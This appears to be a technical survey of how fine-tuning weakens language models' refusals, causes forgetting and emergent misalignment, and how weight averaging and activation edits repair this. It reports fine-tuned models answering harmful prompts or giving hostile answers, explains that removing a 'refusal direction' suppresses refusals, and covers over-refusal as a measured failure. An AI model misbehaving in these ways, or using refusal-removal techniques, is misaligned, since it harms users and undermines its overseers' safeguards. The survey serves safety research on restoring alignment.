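# Undoing the effects of fine-tuning by editing or merging a model's weights or activations

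## What does fine-tuning change, and what counts as undoing it?

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already been trained, using a smaller and more specific dataset. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general chat model on medical questions. The model usually gets better at the new task, but it may also refuse fewer dangerous requests, fail at math problems it used to get right, or give hostile answers on subjects the new data didn't cover. A growing number of methods are designed to reverse such side effects, either by arithmetic on the model's weights or by correcting its internal signals while it runs.

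This section refers to three models. The pretrained model has only been trained to predict text from a large corpus. The original model has also been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which is called alignment, and is ready for use. The fine-tuned model is the original model after further training on narrower data. Papers tend to use "the base model" for either of the first two. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) uses it for the original model, while *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the pretrained one.

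### Weights, activations and the weight update

A language model is a long chain of matrix multiplications with simple non-linear steps in between. Its weights are the numbers in those matrices, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the activations run along a residual stream: one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), to which every layer adds its output. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, write the step through layer $l$ at token position $i$ as

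$$h_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(h_i^{(l)}).$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, works on each position separately. Because both add their outputs to the vector, a direction in this space can carry meaning through many layers, and editing the vector to add or remove a direction can change what the model does.

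The best-known example is the refusal direction. To find candidates, Chhabra and colleagues average the residual stream over harmful prompts and subtract its average over harmless ones, at each layer and at several token positions. They keep a direction that suppresses refusal on harmful prompts when removed and produces refusal on harmless prompts when added.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe it as a search for the change $\Delta\theta$ to the original weights $\theta$ that makes the desired answers $a_i$ in the dataset as probable as possible, given the system prompts $s_i$ and user messages $u_i$:

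$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

Nothing in this formula rewards the model for keeping a skill, or a habit of refusal, that the dataset does not exercise. The change itself is the weight update, $\Delta = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{orig}}$ for each matrix. With an invented matrix of two rows and two columns:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.83 & -0.26 \\ 0.11 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}}_{W_{\text{ft}}} - \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & -0.20 \\ 0.10 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}}_{W_{\text{orig}}} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.03 & -0.06 \\ 0.01 & -0.02 \end{pmatrix}}_{\Delta}$$

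For the input $(1, 2)$, the original matrix gives $(0.40, 1.10)$ and the fine-tuned one gives $(0.31, 1.07)$. For $(2, 1)$, both give the same output because the contributions from the two columns of $\Delta$ cancel. One fixed change to the weights can therefore change the activations a good deal on some inputs and not at all on others. Repair methods and the damage they try to repair both depend on this, and nobody can tell from $\Delta$ alone which prompts it will affect.

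Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix and learns an addition of the form $BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. In the small example above, $\Delta$ has this form because it is the column $(3, 1)$ times the row $(0.01, -0.02)$. At realistic sizes, this takes far fewer numbers than changing the full matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together have about 131,000 at rank 16 (16 columns in $B$, 16 rows in $A$).

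### Safety drift

Qi and colleagues were the first to show that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass through Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly did slightly less harm. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the effect worse.

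Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples has a much larger effect than fine-tuning on harmless data. Ten such examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Qi and colleagues suggest that harmless data weakens safety because the model forgets its alignment or because training for helpfulness conflicts with caution, but their experiment doesn't show which.

Later work mostly reports one of two numbers. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that it answers, so lower is safer. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on either measure, so a third measure, over-refusal, counts refusals of harmless requests, often ones that merely sound alarming. When Abro and Tahir trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on a question-answering dataset called WikiQA, its refusal rate on harmful prompts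 rose from 97% to 100%, which would look like an improvement on its own, but over-refusal also rose from 2.8% to 15.6%.

The most useful figures on how much fine-tuning changes refusal rates come from *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (2026), in which Seth, Sadhu and colleagues present a software library called SafeTune. They used the same training recipe throughout, rank-16 LoRA for one epoch, to train four aligned models on up to five kinds of harmless data each, giving 16 model-data pairs. The table shows the refusal rate before training, averaged over seven benchmarks, and the change after training in percentage points.

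| Original model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

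Fifteen of the 16 models refused fewer harmful prompts after fine-tuning. Training on mathematics lowered refusal rates by 0 to 5.6 percentage points, general instructions by 26 to 44, and code by 0.3 to 64.5. The largest fall was in Llama-3.2-3B, which refused 78.1% of harmful prompts before training on code and 13.6% after. Neither the model nor the subject alone predicts the change, so a model's owner has to measure it. These results come from one training recipe and one random seed, which is a reason to disregard a change of 0.3 points but not the large falls.

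The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench. The two benchmarks use different prompts and score refusals differently (one uses a trained classifier, the other matches the opening words of a refusal), and both differences may contribute to the gap. A general benchmark can also miss the harm that matters to a particular user. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and general refusal fell by only 4 points. But on prompts written to test fair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected attribute rose from 67% to 96%.

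Models that other people have trained and released show the same tendency, though less consistently. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of medical models were less safe than their originals and one, UltraMedical, was consistently safer.

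### Lost skills

The second unwanted effect is catastrophic forgetting, a problem older than language models. Abro and Tahir found a severe case when they used full fine-tuning to train Qwen3.5-4B on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. Accuracy on MedQA rose by 12.2 points, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%.

They trained 14 models in this way, two original models on seven tasks each, and tested each on nine benchmarks unrelated to its task. Thirteen of the 14 lost at least 3 points on at least one benchmark. But of the 126 comparisons, only 30 showed a loss of that size, while 55 showed a gain and 41 stayed about the same. The losses are usually limited to one or two benchmarks, so an average across benchmarks will hide them.

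LoRA does not prevent fine-tuning from damaging a model's other abilities. Tang and colleagues used it to fine-tune the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on SNIPS-7, a dataset for classifying voice commands by intent. The model's score fell from 39.3 to 0.0 on a mathematics benchmark, and from 56.1 to 1.8 and 63.8 to 0.0 on two programming benchmarks.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that learning one fact does not make up for losing another. They therefore measure forgetting as the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly after. They also subtract the forgetting that guessing would produce, since two models that guess at random on two-option questions would appear to show 25% forgetting. Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training, most of them standard industrial recipes,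 they found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Collapses in performance seem to occur with narrow training on a single task.

Harmon and colleagues caution that a wrong answer after training may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or only that the usual question no longer elicits it. One of the coding models they examined would answer a question about a US president and then continue into computer code, which made the answer hard to extract. Scores of zero in mathematics after training on voice commands look more like a change in how the model answers than a loss of mathematical knowledge, though the scores alone can't confirm this. If so, a small correction might reverse a large drop in scores.

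### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They trained an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to programming. Most of the effect disappeared in a control that used nearly identical code but presented it as material for a security course, changing only the apparent intention behind it.

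A model with safety drift complies with harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment can appear even when the user asks an innocent question, so refusal rates can miss it altogether. For this reason, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark built to distinguish the two, reports refusal separately from eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. The usual test for emergent misalignment has a second model grade free-form answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

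The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models trained on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, measured on 168 prompts outside those subjects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad yet uneven.

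The educational-code control does not always hold. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the two versions of the code, the insecure version produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the expected result. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has broad effects. Proposed explanations include a latent "persona" that training strengthens, the intention implied by the data, and properties of the training process itself.

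### A perfect undo that nobody wants

Anyone who still has the original model can reverse all these effects at once by subtracting $\Delta$ from the fine-tuned weights or loading the original file. This undoes the drift and misalignment and restores the lost arithmetic ability, but it also removes the improvements the training was meant to produce. In Abro and Tahir's experiments, fine-tuning improved the intended task by 18.6 points on average, and by 46.8 in one case. The aim is therefore to reverse one effect and keep the rest.

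Abro and Tahir turn this aim into two numbers. Let $s_O$, $s_F$ and $s_R$ be the scores of the original, fine-tuned and repaired models on a benchmark. Then

$$\text{healed} = \frac{s_R - s_F}{s_O - s_F}, \qquad \text{preserved} = \frac{s_R - s_O}{s_F - s_O},$$

where they average the first over benchmarks that fine-tuning damaged and the second over benchmarks that it improved. Restoring the old checkpoint scores 100% healed and 0% preserved. Doing nothing scores 0% and 100%. A repair that brought the medical model's arithmetic from 1.1% back up to 80% would have healed about 86% of that loss, and the interesting question would be how many of the 12.2 points on medical questions it had cost.

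Fine-tuning can be undone selectively only if the wanted and unwanted parts of the weight update, or of the activation changes it causes, can be separated. Every method assumes something about how they separate. Emergent misalignment is an unusual case because the narrow behaviour the model was trained on is itself bad, so an owner who knew this would lose nothing they wanted by going back to the old checkpoint. Selective repair matters more when a few bad examples have got into useful data. Even then, a good test score may mean that the unwanted behaviour has been removed or only that it has been suppressed. Nadaf reports three weight edits that left the underlying disposition in place.

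### What the methods need and what they return

The main practical differences between the methods are what the user must already have and what the method produces. Some methods produce a new checkpoint, a file of weights that can be run like any other model. Others leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged and add a wrapper, which is code that corrects the activations each time the model runs.

| Kind of method | What it needs besides the fine-tuned model | What it returns |
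|---|---|---|
| Averaging with the original, or filtering the weight update | The original model | New checkpoint |
| Adding a safety vector (aligned weights minus less aligned weights) | Two reference checkpoints | New checkpoint |
| Writing the refusal direction into the weights | The original model; harmful and harmless prompts | New checkpoint |
| Activation steering | Access at run time; contrasting prompts | Wrapper |
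| Side network with a gate | The pretrained model; general prompts; a generator trained on other fine-tuned models | Wrapper |

The methods in the first row require the least. Abro and Tahir's own method, which filters the weight update, uses no data and takes at most three minutes on one GPU for the models they tried. Safety vectors seem just as quick, since SafeTune applies one in seconds, but they first require obtaining an aligned reference. Seth and colleagues made theirs by training on human judgements of helpful and harmless answers. Chhabra and colleagues' method belongs in the third row because it computes the refusal direction in the original model and builds it into the fine-tuned model's matrices.

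Wrappers have a clear advantage in that their owner can switch them off. Tang and colleagues attach a small side network with a gate that sets how much correction to apply based on the prompt. When the gate is at zero, the fine-tuned model answers exactly as before. The network requires extra computation for every token, although it adds only about 0.13% to the parameters. Chhabra and colleagues object that steering in general tends to raise false refusals, needs careful tuning for each model, and slows the model down. Customers who fine-tune through a company's online service usually receive neither the weights nor the activations, so they can't apply any of these methods themselves.

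This report includes two related approaches only for comparison. Prevention changes the fine-tuning itself, for instance by penalising movement away from the original weights, and so requires control of the training run. Renewed training means training the finished model again, on refusals or against harmful answers. Seth and colleagues tested both alongside weight repairs on the same models. Both can be effective, but neither guarantees a full recovery. When Qi and colleagues mixed 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, the share of worst-grade replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 22.1%, still four times the original model's 5.5%. Mixing in only 250 examples gave a similar result, 21.8%.

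## What happens when the fine-tuned model is averaged with the original?

The simplest way to undo fine-tuning in part is to take a weighted average of the two models, number by number. For each weight matrix,

$$W_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,W_{\text{orig}} + \lambda\,W_{\text{ft}}.$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, which gives the original model, to 1, which gives the fine-tuned one. Papers use different letters for it, and some apply it to the earlier model, but here $\lambda$ is always the weight on the later model. Averaging needs no training or GPU, and it produces an ordinary checkpoint that runs as fast as either model.

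Since $W_{\text{ft}} = W_{\text{orig}} + \Delta$, the formula simplifies to $W_\lambda = W_{\text{orig}} + \lambda\Delta$. Averaging therefore amounts to going back to the original model and adding a scaled-down copy of the weight update. With the invented matrices from the previous section and $\lambda = 0.5$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & -0.20 \\ 0.10 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix} 0.03 & -0.06 \\ 0.01 & -0.02 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.815 & -0.23 \\ 0.105 & 0.49 \end{pmatrix}$$

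For the input $(1, 2)$, the averaged matrix gives $(0.355, 1.085)$, halfway between the original's $(0.40, 1.10)$ and the fine-tuned model's $(0.31, 1.07)$. For $(2, 1)$, where the update had no effect, it gives the original output. Averaging shrinks every entry of $\Delta$ by the same factor, so the update gets smaller but keeps its direction. With LoRA, multiplying the added matrix $BA$ by $\lambda$ does the same thing.

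The output of a single matrix changes in exact proportion to $\lambda$, but the output of a whole network does not, because there are non-linear steps between the matrices. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a behaviour may be half gone, entirely gone or hardly changed. The method is useful only because different behaviours fade at different rates.

### Why the average works at all

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that works badly. For example, a network with two hidden units can output its input $x$ by computing $\text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(-x)$, where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights into the hidden units are $(1, -1)$, and the weights out of them are also $(1, -1)$. Listing the two units in the opposite order changes both sets of weights to $(-1, 1)$ but doesn't change the function the network computes. The average of these two networks has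 only zeros for weights, so it outputs 0 for every input.

The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, and larger networks have an enormous number of possible orders. A network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each has $(n!)^L$ of them (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*). Two networks trained separately from random starting weights will almost never have the same order, so averaging them combines units that have unrelated functions.

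Researchers measure the damage as a loss barrier. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the error that training tries to reduce. For two models $A$ and $B$ with about the same loss, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, give the barrier as

$$\max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)A + \lambda B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(A) + \mathcal{L}(B)\big).$$

If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected, meaning every model on the straight line between them works about as well as they do.

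Fine-tuning starts from the original model's own weights, so each hidden unit keeps its place and roughly its job. The distance is also small. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for the midpoint of two models, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) - \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} \le \frac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1 - \theta_2\rVert^2,$$

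where $L$ limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change. Halving the distance cuts the worst possible damage to a quarter. The bound gives no guarantee for a long or aggressive fine-tuning run that has moved the weights far, although averaging may still work there.

Pretraining seems to be the reason language models are so easy to average. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), researchers retrained the language model RoBERTa-base from scratch and saved checkpoints along the way. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on the same language task, then tested models with weights between those of the two copies. These in-between models performed better the more pretraining the checkpoint had. With full fine-tuning, they showed no drop in performance after 6,250 pretraining steps. This is a harder test than averaging a fine-tuned model with the original,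 because both copies had moved away from the starting point.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that the midpoint between independently trained networks often has a severe barrier, and that a straight path that avoids this barrier usually requires either shared early training or a reordering of the units. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reports that reordering could not connect networks early in their training, and Kiss and colleagues still found large barriers after reordering in image networks of ordinary width. Averaging a fine-tuned model with its original doesn't require reordering, but it does require the exact checkpoint from which the fine-tuning started, not just another model of the same size and design.

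### Origins in image classification

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) popularized averaging with the original as a way to repair fine-tuned models, and introduced the method as WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). The experiments mainly used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images from the web. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by checking which of several captions, such as "a photo of a lemon", fits it best. It has no separate alignment stage, so the original model is the pretrained model.

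Fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, raised CLIP's accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2%. On five related test sets, which include sketches, sculptures and paintings of the same kinds of object, average accuracy fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. The equal average of the two models scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the other five sets, both higher than either model scored alone. The biggest recovery was on photographs that an older network had misclassified. Accuracy on these was 77.7% before fine-tuning, 65.4% after it and 79.9% after averaging.

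Wortsman and colleagues then tried six further shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The averaged model scored between 1.7 and 23.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model on these shifts, and at most 0.3 points lower on the data used for fine-tuning. Averaging also made the choice of training settings less risky. Models trained with two different learning rates scored only 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart on the shifted sets, so testing only on the target task would not have shown which was better. Averaging largely removed the difference on the shifted sets.

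A good baseline for these results is to pick one of the two models at random for each picture, with odds set by $\lambda$, which would give an accuracy between theirs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the averaged weights did at least as well as this baseline at every $\lambda$, on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets. Part of the explanation may be that the two models make different mistakes. When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the weights is identical to averaging the outputs, so the researchers could see which model determined the result when the two disagreed. The original model was generally more confident on the shifted pictures and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so each tended to determine the result where it was more accurate.

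Kiss and colleagues found a much smaller effect in the same direction. After matching up the units of two image classifiers, they moved one a tenth of the way towards the other, and its accuracy rose by 0.18 points on average. Moving it in a random direction by the same method gave no gain, so averaging seems to draw on something the other network has learned.

Researchers have also used WiSE-FT to test whether a lost skill is still in the weights. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), an image model fine-tuned on one collection of birds had fallen to 71.6 on a held-out collection. Averaging it equally with the pretrained model raised that score to 82.3, while the score on the collection it was fine-tuned on stayed at about 91. Much of the lost ability was therefore recoverable without new training.

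### Skills lost to training from human feedback

Language models have a similar problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer, but it also makes the model lose some skills, a loss known as the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured this loss in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model on the one that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation from French got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

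The team compared averaging with early stopping, two penalties on moving away from the earlier weights, LoRA, a penalty on changes in the model's outputs (distillation), and a moving average kept during training. All of these methods preserved skills but lowered reward somewhat. Averaging the models from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between skills and reward than nearly all the others across their settings. It also beat mixing pretraining data into the RLHF run on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data. That was only about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus, too little to cover everything the model might forget.

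Lin and colleagues explain the result with a simplified classifier. Suppose that two models each rely on $n$ weak features, that they share $n_o$ of them, and that each feature fails with probability $p$. Let $\xi$ be the accuracy gained by averaging the models. The gain for two similar tasks exceeds the gain for two unrelated tasks by

$$\xi_{\text{similar}} - \xi_{\text{unrelated}} = F_p(r\,m) - F_p(m), \qquad m = (1-p)\sqrt{n}, \quad r = \sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}.$$

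Here $F_p$ is a cumulative distribution function, so it never falls as its argument grows, and $r$ is never below 1. If the models share all their features ($n_o = n$), $r$ is 1 and the difference is zero. If they share none, $r$ is $\sqrt{2}$, as if one model had twice as many features. Averaging helps most when the tasks are alike but the models have learned different ways of doing them, since different features are less likely to fail together.

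Results from a one-layer classifier don't prove anything about a transformer, but they lead to a testable prediction. Averaging should help most in the early layers, because these handle basic matters, such as word meaning, that both translation and polite conversation need. The researchers divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only layers 1 to 8 improved both the reward and the older skills. Averaging the other blocks gave different trade-offs.

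They therefore gave each of the three blocks its own mixing weight and held the mean of the weights fixed. To choose the weights, they had the RLHF model answer a set of prompts and looked for the combination that made those answers most probable. This worked better than a single mixing weight for several kinds of RLHF. Six or nine blocks did slightly worse than three, probably because the search began to overfit the reward. On Zephyr-7B-β, a publicly released chat model, the method raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32%, the reading comprehension score from 37.47 to 38.93 and the translation score from 36.55 to 37.23.

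These gains are small, and the GPT-4 comparison uses the unaveraged model, so it doesn't show how much the separate ratios added. The recommended mean is $\lambda = 0.2$, which by the paper's formula keeps only a fifth of the RLHF update. Surprisingly, that was enough to preserve the whole alignment gain, though the right value may well differ for other models.

### Overconfidence

Alignment training can harm a model's calibration as well as its skills. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is perfect. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared pretrained models with their makers' instruction-tuned versions. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, ECE rose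 from 0.02 to 0.53 for Gemma-3-12B and from 0.06 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B. All seven models became much worse calibrated, whether or not their accuracy improved. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy.

Averaging each instruction-tuned model with its pretrained version reversed part of this. At $\lambda = 0.5$, Gemma-3-27B's ECE on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.48 to 0.22, and its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 51.9%, above the pretrained model's 49.4%. Temperature scaling, the usual remedy for overconfidence, divides the model's scores by a constant, so it never changes which answer ranks first and can't improve accuracy. It also needs labelled examples for each task.

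Hu and colleagues mostly used SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights, while plain averaging follows a straight line. The two methods gave almost the same results on most benchmarks. The accuracy gains were larger in larger models, exceeding 4 points for the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma, and the exact mixing weight mattered less there. They offer the interpretation that instruction tuning pushes a model into a narrow region of low loss and averaging moves it back to a flatter one, but they have no theory of why an average should be more accurate than both of the models that went into it.

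### A narrower range of solutions

A related kind of overconfidence affects models trained to reason. Such a model may attempt a math problem many times, after which a vote or a separate scoring model picks one answer. This only helps if the attempts differ. If $\rho$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-\rho)^k.$$

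Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found that fine-tuning on worked solutions pushes models towards always solving some problems and never solving others. This limits how much they gain from repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems. Its average success rate is 50% with one attempt at each problem and about 94% with four. A model that always solves the first problem and never solves the second also averages 50% with one attempt, but it stays at 50% however many attempts it makes.

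They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on 30,000 math problems for ten passes through the data. Success on a single attempt kept improving, while success over 4 or 32 attempts peaked early and then fell. To find out why, they sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. With more training, Gemma's solutions had fewer distinct answers, fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic steps and more similar wording, until most of the probability rested on a single line of reasoning. The consequences follow from an upper bound on average success across problems:

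$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Pass@}k] \le 1 - \Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\rho)\Big)^{k/2}.$$

Training lowers the average error $\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]$, which helps, but it also increases the variance between problems, which hurts more as $k$ grows.

To fix this, they averaged the latest checkpoint equally with an early one, saved after the first pass through the data. The averaged model succeeded on a single attempt at least as often as the late checkpoint, and it almost completely recovered success over many attempts. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the averaged Gemma model scored 5 to 7% higher than the final checkpoint when a vote or a scoring model chose among its attempts, and the gap widened with more attempts. Only averaging reduced both terms in the bound; sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, increased variety but lowered accuracy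 on each attempt.

The benefit carried over to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts and so depends on those attempts being varied. Dang and colleagues reached higher single-attempt accuracy with less data when they started from the averaged model than when they started from either the early or the late checkpoint. They also prove that, in a simplified problem with several equally good strategies, standard reinforcement learning eventually settles on one. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this but keeps the strategies in their starting proportions, so it does not restore variety lost earlier.

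Most of these experiments used small models, and the paper leaves open whether the method has other limits at larger scale. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on general reasoning data narrowed less severely, and averaging its final checkpoint with one from the third of five passes again improved both measures on competition mathematics. All these averages use a checkpoint saved during fine-tuning, which someone who downloads only the finished model may not have.

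### Restoring refusals

The same calculation can reverse safety drift. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), Farn, Su and colleagues averaged aligned chat models with versions of the same models fine-tuned on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four tasks with LoRA, using three random seeds for each. They then measured attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HEx-PHI (330 prompts), using a trained classifier to judge the answers. The table gives the results of plain averaging for two of the three models. Each cell shows the attack success rates of the original, fine-tuned and averaged models, in that order.

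| Model and task | Task score | AdvBench attack success | HEx-PHI attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reasoning | 61.3 / 67.8 / 69.2 | 0.0 / 4.3 / 0.6% | 1.2 / 12.4 / 6.4% |
| Llama, medical dialogue | 52.4 / 57.1 / 57.4 | 0.0 / 30.1 / 0.3% | 1.2 / 38.9 / 4.1% |
| Llama, code | 71.6 / 74.2 / 75.3 | 0.0 / 2.3 / 0.7% | 1.2 / 11.7 / 4.3% |
| Llama, tool use | 89.8 / 89.9 / 92.7 | 0.0 / 0.8 / 0.8% | 1.2 / 3.5 / 2.4% |
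| Qwen, reasoning | 24.2 / 65.9 / 67.0 | 0.4 / 2.4 / 1.0% | 9.1 / 17.9 / 12.3% |
| Qwen, medical dialogue | 52.7 / 57.5 / 57.2 | 0.4 / 0.8 / 0.5% | 9.1 / 12.4 / 11.1% |
| Qwen, code | 85.9 / 88.1 / 89.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.3% | 9.1 / 8.0 / 7.9% |
| Qwen, tool use | 93.6 / 93.7 / 94.9 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.1% | 9.1 / 8.1 / 9.4% |

The medical Llama is the clearest success. Fine-tuning raised its attack success rate on AdvBench from zero to 30%, and averaging brought it down to 0.3% without lowering its task score. On HEx-PHI, averaging lowered the attack success rate in ten of the 12 combinations of model and task. It raised the rate slightly for Qwen and Gemma on tool use, where fine-tuning had done little or no harm. Task scores rose in nine of the 12 cases and fell by no more than 0.3 points in the other three.

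However, recovery was often incomplete. The reasoning Llama still answered 6.4% of the HEx-PHI prompts, five times the original rate, so averaging reversed only about half of the increase. Dropout and weight decay, two common safeguards against overfitting, were much less reliable. They left the same model with AdvBench rates above 15%, higher than after fine-tuning without them. Farn and colleagues also found that averaging restored most of Llama's lost ability to follow exact instructions. They tested direct requests but not jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), and did not measure over-refusal.

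### One number for every change

If $\Delta$ is the sum of a wanted part and an unwanted part, multiplying it by $\lambda$ shrinks both by the same factor. If behaviour changed in proportion to the weights, averaging would be a poor trade-off, because reversing 40% of the damage would also reverse 40% of the gain. Abro and Tahir's healed and preserved percentages would then always add up to 100.

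Averaging worked far better on the medical Llama, where it undid 92% of the damage on HEx-PHI and kept 106% of the task gain. Apparently, most of the benefit of fine-tuning appeared well before the full update was applied, and much of the harm appeared near the end. Averaging works when the benefit comes before the harm, but that order depends on the model and the training, and changing $\lambda$ doesn't affect it.

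Averaging can also scale down alignment training itself. Hu and colleagues do this with Gemma-3-12B and report several scores for the same averaged models. In this case, the aim is to keep the safety that training taught while reducing the overconfidence it caused.

| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE (lower is better) | Instruction following (IFEval) | Safety on ToxiGen (higher is safer) |
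|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.17 | 35.5% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

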